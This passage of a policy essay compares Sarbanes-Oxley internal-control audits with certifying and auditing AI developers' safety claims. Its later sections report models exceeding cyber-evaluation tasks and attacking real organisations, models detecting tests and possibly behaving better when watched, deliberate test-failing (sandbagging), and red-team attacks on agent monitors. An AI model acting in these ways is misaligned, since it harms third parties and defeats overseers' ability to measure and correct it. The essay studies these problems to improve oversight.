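Peter Iliev came closer to testing the law itself in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). Companies with less than $75 million of stock held by outside investors could delay, while those just above that line had to start complying in 2004. A company with $80 million of this stock is much like one with $70 million, so a difference between the two groups probably comes from the rule. Some companies seemed to keep themselves under the line on purpose, which would have biased the comparison, so Iliev sorted companies by their size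 in 2002, before they had much reason to stay small.

Iliev found that companies that had to comply with Section 404 reported more conservative earnings, with fewer signs of inflated accruals. They also paid much higher audit fees, and on balance compliance lowered the market value of small companies. His study is probably the best-designed one on Section 404, but conservative accounts aren't necessarily accurate, since a company can also mislead investors by understating its profit. An effect at a company worth around $75 million also may not hold at one worth thousands of times as much, where the fees are trivial and the accounts are far harder to check.

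Managers may also have changed how they manipulated earnings. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys studied American companies from 1987 to 2005. Manipulation through accruals rose steadily until 2002 and then fell significantly, while manipulation through real business decisions had been declining and rose after 2002. Such decisions include cutting research spending in December, offering customers discounts to buy early, or making more goods than the company needs so that each one carries less of the factory's fixed cost. Companies that had only just hit an earnings target showed the same shift.

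Auditors can't object to a discount that the accounts record correctly, even if it gives investors a misleading impression of the business's performance. This may be worse for investors than false bookkeeping, because the company gives up real money to create that impression. The study compares periods, so the scandals themselves could explain part of the change, and it covers Sarbanes-Oxley as a whole rather than Section 404 alone. Still, the two trends reversed at about the same time and in opposite directions, which a general increase in honesty would not easily explain.

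Control audits may even have made some financial audits worse. *Mandatory Internal Control Audits, Audit Adjustments, and Financial Reporting Quality* (Lennox and Wu, 2022) examines China's version of the rule. It uses data on audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor makes to a company's draft accounts before publication, which outsiders in America never see. Adjustments fell after control audits became compulsory. Lennox and Wu argue that once auditors had to disclose control weaknesses publicly, each error became a source of conflict, because a serious mistake in the draft suggests that the controls had failed. They argue that this gave companies more reason to hide errors from their auditors and gave auditors more reason to avoid finding them.

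Fewer corrections could also mean that better controls had produced drafts with fewer errors. But some American evidence supports Lennox and Wu. In *Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits* (2019), Lori Bhaskar, Joseph Schroeder and Marcy Shepardson compared small companies from 2007 to 2013 and found more material misstatements where auditors had examined both the controls and the accounts than where they had examined only the accounts. Auditors who trust controls they have tested badly may check too few of the figures.

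### What signatures did on their own

Section 404 took effect two years after the certification requirement, so researchers had a short period in which to study certifications without control audits. An SEC order in the summer of 2002 gave them an even cleaner test. It required the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to their recent reports, most by 14 August.

Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007) that the companies' share prices, trading volume and volatility barely reacted, whether or not the executives signed on time. Beverly Hirtle found that share prices rose at large banks when their chief executives certified, but both the rise and the sample were small. Investors might learn more from a signature at a bank because banks are unusually hard for outsiders to assess.

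A share price can show whether investors learned something from an executive's signature, but not whether the executive read the accounts more carefully before signing, which was the purpose of the rule. Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou tested this more directly in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (2006), and found that companies reported lower abnormal accruals and recognised losses sooner once their officers had to certify. *Sarbanes‐Oxley Act, perceived earnings quality and cost of capital* compares 2001 with 2003 and finds that investors came to trust earnings more and companies could raise equity more cheaply.

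Both comparisons cover the worst of the accounting scandals, and the second begins in the year Enron failed. Executives and auditors would have become more careful after that even without a certification requirement. The evidence that certification alone made companies more truthful is weak, and it is unlikely to improve because every listed company has certified its reports since 2002.

### Whether the reports warn in time

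A report on internal controls is most useful if it identifies a weakness before investors find out that the accounts are wrong. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber tested how often reports did this. They studied companies that had restated their accounts and later attributed the errors to weak controls. These companies must have had a weakness when they published the original figures, so all of them should have reported one at the time, but only about a third did. That share also fell over time, even though one would expect companies and auditors to improve with practice.

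Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to disclose an existing weakness if they were large, needed to raise money or used a big audit firm. The companies with the most to lose from reporting a weakness were therefore among the least likely to report one. Companies were more likely to disclose after a change of auditor or management, when the new people could blame the weakness on their predecessors.

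GAO describes a 2023 study with nearly the same result. Of the companies whose accounts later proved unreliable, 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the false figures or the year before. The other 66% had a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. The researchers called auditors "somewhat effective" at giving early warnings, which seems generous given that most of the warnings came after the event.

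Companies may have good reason not to report weaknesses in their internal controls. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined what happened to companies after they restated their accounts. If the law worked as Congress intended, companies that had hidden their weaknesses should have fared worse than those that had reported them. The researchers found no sign of this, and class actions, management departures and auditor departures were all more common at companies that had reported their weaknesses beforehand.

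A likely explanation is that once a company discloses a weakness, it can no longer plead ignorance, and its own report helps plaintiffs prove what its executives knew. It's also possible that the companies that disclosed had more serious problems and would have been sued anyway. But the study could only include companies that eventually restated, which leaves out those that hid a weakness and never got caught. Staying silent may therefore benefit companies even more than the results suggest.

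The reports are better at identifying companies with serious problems. In *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (2017), Dain Donelson, Matthew Ege and John McInnis examined 127 accounting frauds. Auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of them (28%) were discovered, and a reported weakness helped predict the discovery of a fraud within three years. This link came mostly from weaknesses that affected the whole company, such as executives' ability to override controls, and much less from faults in a single account.

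A warning like this is useful even though it is not very precise. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 companies are committing fraud, and that auditors have reported weaknesses at 28% of the fraudulent companies and 10% of the honest ones. Auditors would then have flagged 1,018 companies, of which 28 were fraudulent. A flagged company would be more than three times as likely to be committing fraud as an unflagged one, but about 97% of the flagged companies would be honest, and auditors would have missed 72 frauds. An investor could reasonably ask more questions when auditors report a weakness, but would be unwise to assume that a company is honest because they reported none.

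### What the auditor adds

Judging by the published record, auditors seem to add almost nothing to management's own assessment of a company's internal controls. The SEC searched its database for companies where management and the auditor had reached different conclusions, and found two.

That figure is misleading because managers and auditors share their findings before either publishes, and the auditor does much of the work behind both reports. Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham obtained audit firms' working papers, which outsiders rarely see, for *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011). They found that auditors had detected about three-quarters of the problems that remained at year-end, mostly by testing controls. Managers had often rated a problem as less serious than the auditor did, and the auditor had overruled them.

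Auditors don't always audit internal controls well. The PCAOB disclosed in 2013 that 15% of the control audits it had inspected were ineffective, according to *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control* (Schroeder and Shepardson, 2016). Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so the rate across all audits was probably lower.

In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated what investors lose when small companies are exempt from having an auditor check their internal controls. They studied exempt companies from 2007 to 2014 and inferred which had probably claimed effective controls while having weak ones.

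| Effect of the exemption, all companies together | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Earnings lost because companies didn't fix weak controls | $719 million |
| Fall in market value delayed because investors didn't know | $935 million |

The savings come to $73,165 a year for each company. On these figures, the exemption cost shareholders more than it saved them. In a letter opposing the SEC's proposal, PRI, a network of large investors, similarly argued that the harm from misreporting plausibly exceeds the savings in fees.

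The two losses shouldn't be added together, since lower earnings are one of the reasons a company's market value falls. The $935 million in lost market value isn't money destroyed, because the buyer of an overpriced share loses roughly what the seller gains. The lost earnings are the more important figure. That estimate depends on how well Ge, Koester and McVay identified the companies that had misreported, which nobody can check because there is no definitive list of those companies. But the true loss would have to be lower than the estimate by almost half before the savings exceeded it.

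More recent evidence points the other way. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue below $100 million from the auditor attestation requirement. A 2024 working paper by Jennifer McCallen, Roy Schmardebeck and colleagues, which the SEC describes as a contrasting view, compared these companies with others that still needed an attestation. Far fewer of the exempt companies got one, but they reported material weaknesses about as often as before, and the quality of their accounts didn't fall measurably.

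This is direct evidence about removing the requirement, as the SEC now wants to do, whereas most of the older studies looked at imposing it. It may still understate the harm. Many of the companies were young biotechnology firms with hardly any sales and simple accounts. Auditors had also reviewed their controls until recently, and controls tend to decay gradually as staff leave and nobody checks them. Accountants have far more opportunities to make mistakes at a company that builds data centres, sells subscriptions in a hundred countries and pays suppliers with its own shares.

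Fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to get an attestation in 2024, by the SEC's count. Those that volunteer may be advertising a good year rather than consistently better controls. *The role of voluntary internal control reporting in earnings quality* covers Chinese companies that published their first voluntary control report in 2007. Those with a clean report had better-quality earnings that year, but not the year before. If their controls had been better all along, the earlier accounts should have been better too.

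### What it costs

Auditors don't bill separately for examining controls, so even the direct cost is partly guesswork. GAO measured how much total audit fees rose at a sample of companies that had recently lost their exemption. Most of the other estimates in this table come from the SEC's review of the research.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Amount per company |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2025 | Median rise in audit fees in the year a company became subject to attestation | $219,000, or 13% |
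| SEC, 2019 | Total yearly cost of attestation | $210,000 |
| Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, 2017 | Rise in yearly audit fees | About $100,000, or 8.8% |
| SEC staff survey | First-year cost including consultants and the company's own staff | $759,000 |
| Protiviti survey, 2023 | Yearly internal cost of compliance at companies with over $10 billion in revenue, excluding the auditor | About $1.8 million |

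Fees also rose by a median of $80,000 in the year before the change, as companies prepared for it, and by $47,000 in the year after. GAO warns that the results from its sample of only 98 companies may not apply to others, but they are consistent with a figure from the accounting profession. American audit firms stand to lose more than $400 million in fees under the SEC's proposal, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. That is about $250,000 for each of the 1,596 companies that the proposal would exempt from the requirement.

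A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditor had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the auditor's fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's growing demands, but PCAOB officials replied that their standard had not changed since 2007.

These costs are a heavy burden for small companies but a negligible one for large companies. Ivy Zhang found in 2007 that when the SEC gave the smallest companies more time to comply, their market value rose by 1.3% relative to that of similar companies with less time. The extra time made no significant difference for companies with a median value of about $509 million.

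The indirect costs are much more uncertain. Sarbanes-Oxley may have discouraged some companies from going public, and several studies found that more companies left the stock market after 2002. But Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu estimated in 2024 that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed companies. Companies may also recover some of the cost through cheaper capital. In a separate 2009 paper, Ashbaugh-Skaife and the same colleagues found that when a company that had reported a control problem later received a clean opinion, its cost of equity fell by about 1.5 percentage points. For a company with $1 billion of equity, that would be worth about $15 million a year, far more than any of the fees in the table. Few companies, however, start with a reported control problem.

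### Forecasts and other unaudited statements

Nearly all of this research concerns audited accounts. *Internal Control and Management Guidance* (2009), by Mei Feng, Chan Li and Sarah McVay, instead examines the profit forecasts that companies often give investors, which auditors do not check. Managers at companies with ineffective internal controls made less accurate forecasts.

Feng, Li and McVay argue that managers build forecasts from the company's internal monthly figures, so even an honest manager will mislead investors if those figures are wrong. They tested this by separating the weaknesses by type. When the weakness affected revenue or the cost of goods, which matter most for predicting profit, the effect on forecast accuracy was three times as large. General mismanagement would not easily explain this difference, but volatile sales might, since they could make it harder for a company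 both to forecast and to keep accurate sales records.

Like these forecasts, a developer's risk report is a public statement that no auditor has examined, written by people who depend on records that others in the company keep. The SEC also cites research linking better controls to better inventory tracking and more efficient investment, which suggests that managers use the improved records in their own decisions.

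### The argument over the evidence

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Yale law professor Roberta Romano argued that Congress had passed the law in a panic a few months before an election. She said it was filled with proposals that people had been promoting for years and that had little to do with Enron. She reviewed the research on several of the law's main requirements, including officer certification, and concluded that the research gave little reason to expect them to work. She proposed making them optional, so that companies could adopt the ones their investors valued.

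John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan, both at Harvard, reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) and judged the law much more favorably. They found that its direct costs had been substantial, especially for small companies, but had declined over time, and that financial reporting seemed to have improved. They conceded that the research linking the improvement to the law was weak, and that nobody could say whether the law's benefits to society exceeded its costs.

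Romano wrote when companies had only just begun to publish control reports, so she couldn't judge Section 404's later effects. Her objection to certification has held up fairly well. The studies of repaired weaknesses and of companies near the $75 million threshold seem to justify Coates and Srinivasan's cautious approval of Section 404, at least for the quality of the accounts. Their caution about its net benefits is still warranted, because McCallen and colleagues' results conflict with Ge, Koester and McVay's.

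The remaining disagreement is largely over who bears the burden of proof. Romano argues that a requirement nobody can show to be worthwhile should be voluntary, and that the 94% of exempt companies that decline an attestation suggest it isn't worth the money. But the SEC itself points out that no single company, when deciding whether to pay, takes into account the benefit to investors of being able to trust the market in general. The managers who decide are also the people whose work the auditor would examine, and Rice, Weber and Wu's findings suggest that they would be rational to refuse even if their shareholders would gain.

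Averages can also hide a small number of damaging frauds. Taylor, Schroeder and colleagues (2019) made this point to the SEC while it was considering the revenue exemption, in a letter republished as *Amendments to the Accelerated Filer and Large Filer Definitions*. They warned that even one or two additional frauds at companies of the size to be exempted would hurt employees, customers and suppliers as well as shareholders. Fraud is rare, accounting for 312 of 18,797 restatements over 25 years, according to another study that GAO cites. A comparison of a few hundred exempt companies over three or four years could easily miss a small increase in the risk of a fraud like Enron's.

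### What could carry over to safety claims

The findings about incentives should apply best to AI developers, since they concern how executives and auditors behave when an honest report can hurt the company. An AI developer that discloses a weakness in its containment gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the problem, just as a company that discloses weak accounting controls does. Developers would probably also be slow to volunteer for audits, and more willing after a good result. Lennox and Wu's finding suggests that a safety auditor who must publish every serious failure may hear about fewer of them from the developer's staff.

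Cohen, Dey and Lys found that managers who could no longer adjust the books changed the business to produce the figures they wanted. This finding probably also applies to AI developers. If auditors checked the tests a developer runs before releasing a model, the developer might do its riskiest work on models it never releases. It could also train a model to fail a particular test of a dangerous skill while keeping the skill.

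The evidence that control audits improve accuracy is harder to apply to AI safety claims, because it depends on features of accounting that safety testing mostly lacks. Most importantly, a company's accounts can eventually be checked against the cash it receives. A company that overstates what its customers owe will usually have to admit it within a year or two, when they fail to pay. Auditors can then learn from their mistakes, and researchers can find out which control reports were wrong. A developer that underestimates a model's ability to help with a biological attack may never find out, because the model may become obsolete before anyone tries to use it for one.

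Financial auditors also have thousands of similar transactions to sample, and a common unit, money, for judging whether an error is large. Some safety procedures produce similar records. A developer might have hundreds of approvals for access to a model's weights, or hundreds of alerts that staff had to answer within 30 minutes, and an auditor could test 40 of them much as they would test 40 transfers between accounts. The Section 404 research therefore applies most directly to statements of compliance with such procedures. It offers much less support for auditing a judgement that the risk from a model is low, because there may be only one assessment and no agreed measure of error.

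Researchers would also struggle to tell whether safety audits worked. Iliev could compare hundreds of companies on either side of an arbitrary threshold, but the effects of Section 404 are still disputed after twenty years. METR's survey covered twelve developers with safety frameworks. If all of them had to undergo audits from the same date, researchers would have no unaudited developers to compare them with.

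## What certified and audited safety claims would involve

An AI developer that wanted to certify a safety claim the way companies certify their accounts would need a counterpart for each part of the Sarbanes-Oxley process. Developers already have some of these, such as release approvals and incident reports, but others don't exist yet, including an agreed way to measure how safely a model behaves. The table below uses the example claim that a model rarely acts outside its permitted environment.

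| Part of the process | For accounts | For the safety claim | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | This equipment cost $2 billion | The model left its permitted environment in under 1% of tasks | Developers seldom state claims this exactly |
| Measurement standard | Accounting rules, and COSO for the controls | Shared definitions of a task and an escape | No agreed standard |
| Control | An invoice and a second approval | Rules for choosing tests, logging, sign-off and escalation | Partly in place |
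| Test | A sample of transactions | A sample of approvals and alerts, and fresh tests of the model | Possible, with limits |
| Material weakness | A large error could get through uncaught | The claim could be false without anyone noticing | No agreed threshold |
| Certifying officer | Chief executive and finance chief | Chief executive and head of safety | The jobs exist |
| Auditor | An accounting firm | An outside evaluator such as METR | Very few |
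| Auditor's inspector | PCAOB | A new public or industry body | Proposals |
| Penalty | SEC action, fines, and prison for knowing falsehoods | Fines for the company and for officers who knowingly sign a false statement | Mainly state fines on developers |

### Making the claim precise

An auditor can't test a claim that a model "rarely" leaves its permitted environment, because "rarely" sets no threshold. Suppose a developer instead claims that its model did so in fewer than 1% of the 200,000 internal tasks it ran as an agent last quarter. A count of 2,000 or more would prove that claim false.

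The developer would still have to decide what to count. A blocked attempt to reach a forbidden server may matter as much as a successful one. A list of permitted network connections isn't enough either. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, so none of the nine would have counted as escapes under a claim about network boundaries.

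AI developers lack the detailed rules that accountants have for questions like these. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says she thinks this makes talk of auditing premature. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators.

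Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) suggests that companies can be somewhat more orderly than this. Anthropic divides its case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, and breaks two of them into smaller ones, so an auditor could follow the argument step by step. But the claims use terms such as "low" and "very unlikely", so two honest auditors could disagree about whether the same evidence supports them.

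Cotra's objection is convincing for judgements of that kind, but less so for claims about how often something happened. A developer can define an escape in writing, and an auditor can check that staff applied the definition consistently, even if a competitor uses a different one. Readers couldn't compare the two companies, but they could hold each to its own definition.

### The controls behind the claim

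At least four controls would have to work before anyone could rely on the 1% figure.

| Control | What it should ensure | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Test selection | People outside the team that built the model choose the tests in advance and record every run | Compare the list of runs with computing records and look for missing ones |
| Logging | The company has a complete record of what the model did | Stage some escapes and see whether the logs capture them |
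| Sign-off | A named person sees the results before giving the model wider access | Compare the dates of a sample of approvals and results |
| Incident escalation | Staff report a possible escape quickly to someone who can stop the work | Follow a sample of alerts from the alarm to the final decision |

Logs are only useful if they are complete. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

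Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The company found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic discovered the missing set because it was preparing records for an outsider, so expecting outside scrutiny may improve a company's records even before the outsider reads them.

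Evaluators have also begun to attack controls, which gives better evidence than reading the policy that describes them. METR lists two such exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In the other, an employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

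Escalation is harder to audit well. OpenAI's on-call staff responded to the June alert about its agents but let the evaluation continue, so an auditor who checked only for a response would have recorded a pass. The control would need to specify who may decide to continue and what they must find out before deciding.

If one of these controls failed, the auditor would have to decide whether the failure was a material weakness. Suppose the hypothetical developer's logging had stopped working, unnoticed, for 3% of its 200,000 tasks. Those 6,000 unlogged tasks could include three times as many escapes as the claim allows. An auditor could reasonably report a material weakness even if the model had never escaped, just as a financial auditor can report one before a faulty control has led to a misstated figure.

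Escapes cannot be added up the way accounting errors can, because they have no common unit. A total that combines 1,900 harmless visits to a forbidden website with one attack on a hospital is meaningless. The developer would need a separate claim about severe incidents, with a much lower limit.

### What clean tests can prove

Logs record what a model has already done, so before release a developer depends mostly on tests. A model that passes every test may still fail fairly often in use.

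If the model's true failure rate is p, and each test is independent of the others, the chance of getting n clean tests in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest plausible value of p is the one at which a clean run of n trials would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

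| Clean tests, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that rate would mean in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

300 clean tests are just enough to support a claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't establish that. With one failure in 300, the developer could only claim a rate below about 1.6%, and would need about 475 tests in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1%.

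Small batches of tests can miss even common problems. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about 21% of AISI's runs. If that was the true rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a one-in-ten chance of never seeing it happen.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and a developer can easily violate that assumption. It might build 300 tests by writing ten scenarios and rewording each one 30 times. If the model handles every version of a scenario the same way, the developer in effect has only ten tests, and the highest plausible failure rate is about 26%. An auditor would need to examine how the developer built the tests as well as count them.

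Sampling works badly for rare disasters. Anthropic's first scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If an auditor picked 3,000 of them at random and found no incidents, the auditor still couldn't rule out a rate of 0.1%, or about 472,000 incidents, though nobody thinks there were that many. A company that wants to say it had no severe escapes has to search every transcript, and the auditor has to test how good the search was.

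### When a model suspects a test

All this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which there is strong reason to doubt. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases when AISI tested it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, and such a model may give the answers it thinks evaluators expect.

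Suppose the hypothetical developer runs its 300 tests, gets no failures, and then finds that the model suspected it was being tested in 96% of them. That leaves only 12 tests in which it apparently suspected nothing, and 12 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%. If the model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, and rarely suspects one in real use, the certified figure of 1% could be more than twenty times too low.

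In this example, the certificate would be wrong even if independent staff chose the tests, the logs were complete, the right person signed, and an auditor confirmed it all, because none of those steps checks whether the tests resemble real use. Financial auditors rarely face this problem, because an invoice doesn't change when an auditor picks it. Employees may behave differently during an audit, which is one reason auditors sometimes count a company's stock without warning.

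The 96% figure doesn't prove that the model behaved differently, because it may have considered the possibility of a test and then done what it would have done anyway. A model that is just as suspicious in ordinary use might also behave well there while the suspicion lasted. But outsiders can't easily tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only under observation. When AISI replayed its earlier cyber test, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also more often mentioned being tested. Either greater safety or greater suspicion could explain the improvement.

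Suspicion that a scenario is simulated can also make a model more dangerous, because the model may attack a real target that it would otherwise have refused to attack. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet.

Developers can respond by making tests more realistic or by relying more on what models do in real work. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with other AI agents that look for misbehaviour. But monitoring, which commonly involves one AI model reading another's actions and written reasoning, is also becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's warning, reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring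 possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

A less misleading certificate would publish the share of tests in which the model voiced suspicion and give a separate upper bound on the failure rate for the rest. In the example, readers would see "under 1% overall, up to 22% where the model voiced no suspicion". The developer would dislike the second figure, but it is more relevant to how the model acts when it thinks nobody is checking. This approach still depends on the model writing its suspicions down.

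### Who would sign

The natural people to sign a safety claim would be the chief executive and whoever runs the safety framework. At Anthropic, the second signer would probably be Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer. At Meta, it might be the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk.

These people may have a lot to gain from a release. Finance chiefs have a similar conflict because they often own shares that rise with profits, and Congress responded by making them personally answerable for what they signed. A safety officer could similarly certify that, to the officer's knowledge, the claim is accurate and omits nothing important, and that the officer has evaluated the four controls and disclosed any serious weakness in them.

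An officer who certifies a safety claim will want help checking it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose giving the job to internal auditors, who work for the company but report directly to its board. Most listed companies already have such a team. At AI developers, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing this sort of assurance about governance or compliance with safety frameworks. They favour having an employee lead the audits and bring in outside specialists. The specialists add some independence, and the most sensitive material can stay with a few insiders.

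Audits can work at three levels. For the example claim, a model-level audit would check whether the escape tests measure what they are meant to measure. A system-level audit would cover the sandbox, the logs and the alarms. A governance-level audit would establish who approved the release and whether the board heard about problems.

| Level of audit | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
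|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast | High | High |
| System | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |

The ratings in this table, from Gomez and colleagues, help explain why critics fear that safety audits would become a box-ticking exercise. The cheapest and least disruptive audits reveal the least about the model. A company under pressure could commission a thorough review of its committees, get a clean report and announce that it had passed an audit. To prevent this, the rules would have to require all three levels of audit for a claim about a model's behaviour, and make the auditor say which levels the work covered.

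The pace of model releases is an equally serious problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual attestation as of 31 December could describe a model the company replaces before the auditor publishes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. For the worked claim, giving the model a new tool or altering its sandbox might end the certificate. A developer that makes such changes every week would almost never hold a valid certificate unless it automated much of the testing. Auditing the controls partly avoids this problem, because a good rule for escalating incidents can stay in use across several models.

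### Who would audit

Brundage and colleagues sort possible audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence a reader can have in the results. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

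The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors would see more private information and rely less on management's word. An auditor at that level might compare the 1% figure with the raw logs and interview the engineers who ran the tests. The auditor would need something like the fourth level to rule out hidden failed runs, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, investors and customers would therefore have to accept that a determined company could deceive its safety auditor.

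The auditor also has to be willing to report bad news about the company that hired it. The standard warning is Arthur Andersen, whose fees from Enron gave it a reason not to. Brundage and colleagues propose making auditors disclose their financial ties, standardising contracts so companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and imposing a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want researchers to look urgently for ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the client.

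METR reviews Anthropic but takes no payment from it, which avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

Social ties, like money, can compromise an evaluator. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works in a building shared with employees of AI laboratories. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if its staff had to be as independent as financial auditors. The field is small, and people who understand these models well often know those who build them, so strict rules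 on social ties might leave hardly anyone qualified. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and this objection is harder to answer.

Developers have reason to be careful about giving outside auditors access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

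An evaluator can also cause harm by testing a dangerous model badly. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people. Before resuming most of them, it tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and redesigned its tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Safety auditors would therefore need their own containment controls, which accounting firms have never had to consider.

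### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the closest thing so far to a trial of an outside safety audit. In May, METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. METR disagreed with the argument but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

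A financial auditor would recognise the distinction, since accounts can be right even if the controls behind them are poor. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report after the review.

METR had much less material for its next review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But investors would not trust an audit opinion that the client could have suppressed, because they would never learn about the unfavourable ones.

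METR had far better access for the work it published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's own list of what it had access to, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, computing use, forecasts, and test scores for models Anthropic had not released. METR didn't try those models itself or ask to.

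METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

This access let METR compare Anthropic's public statement with the private evidence. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more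 informative.

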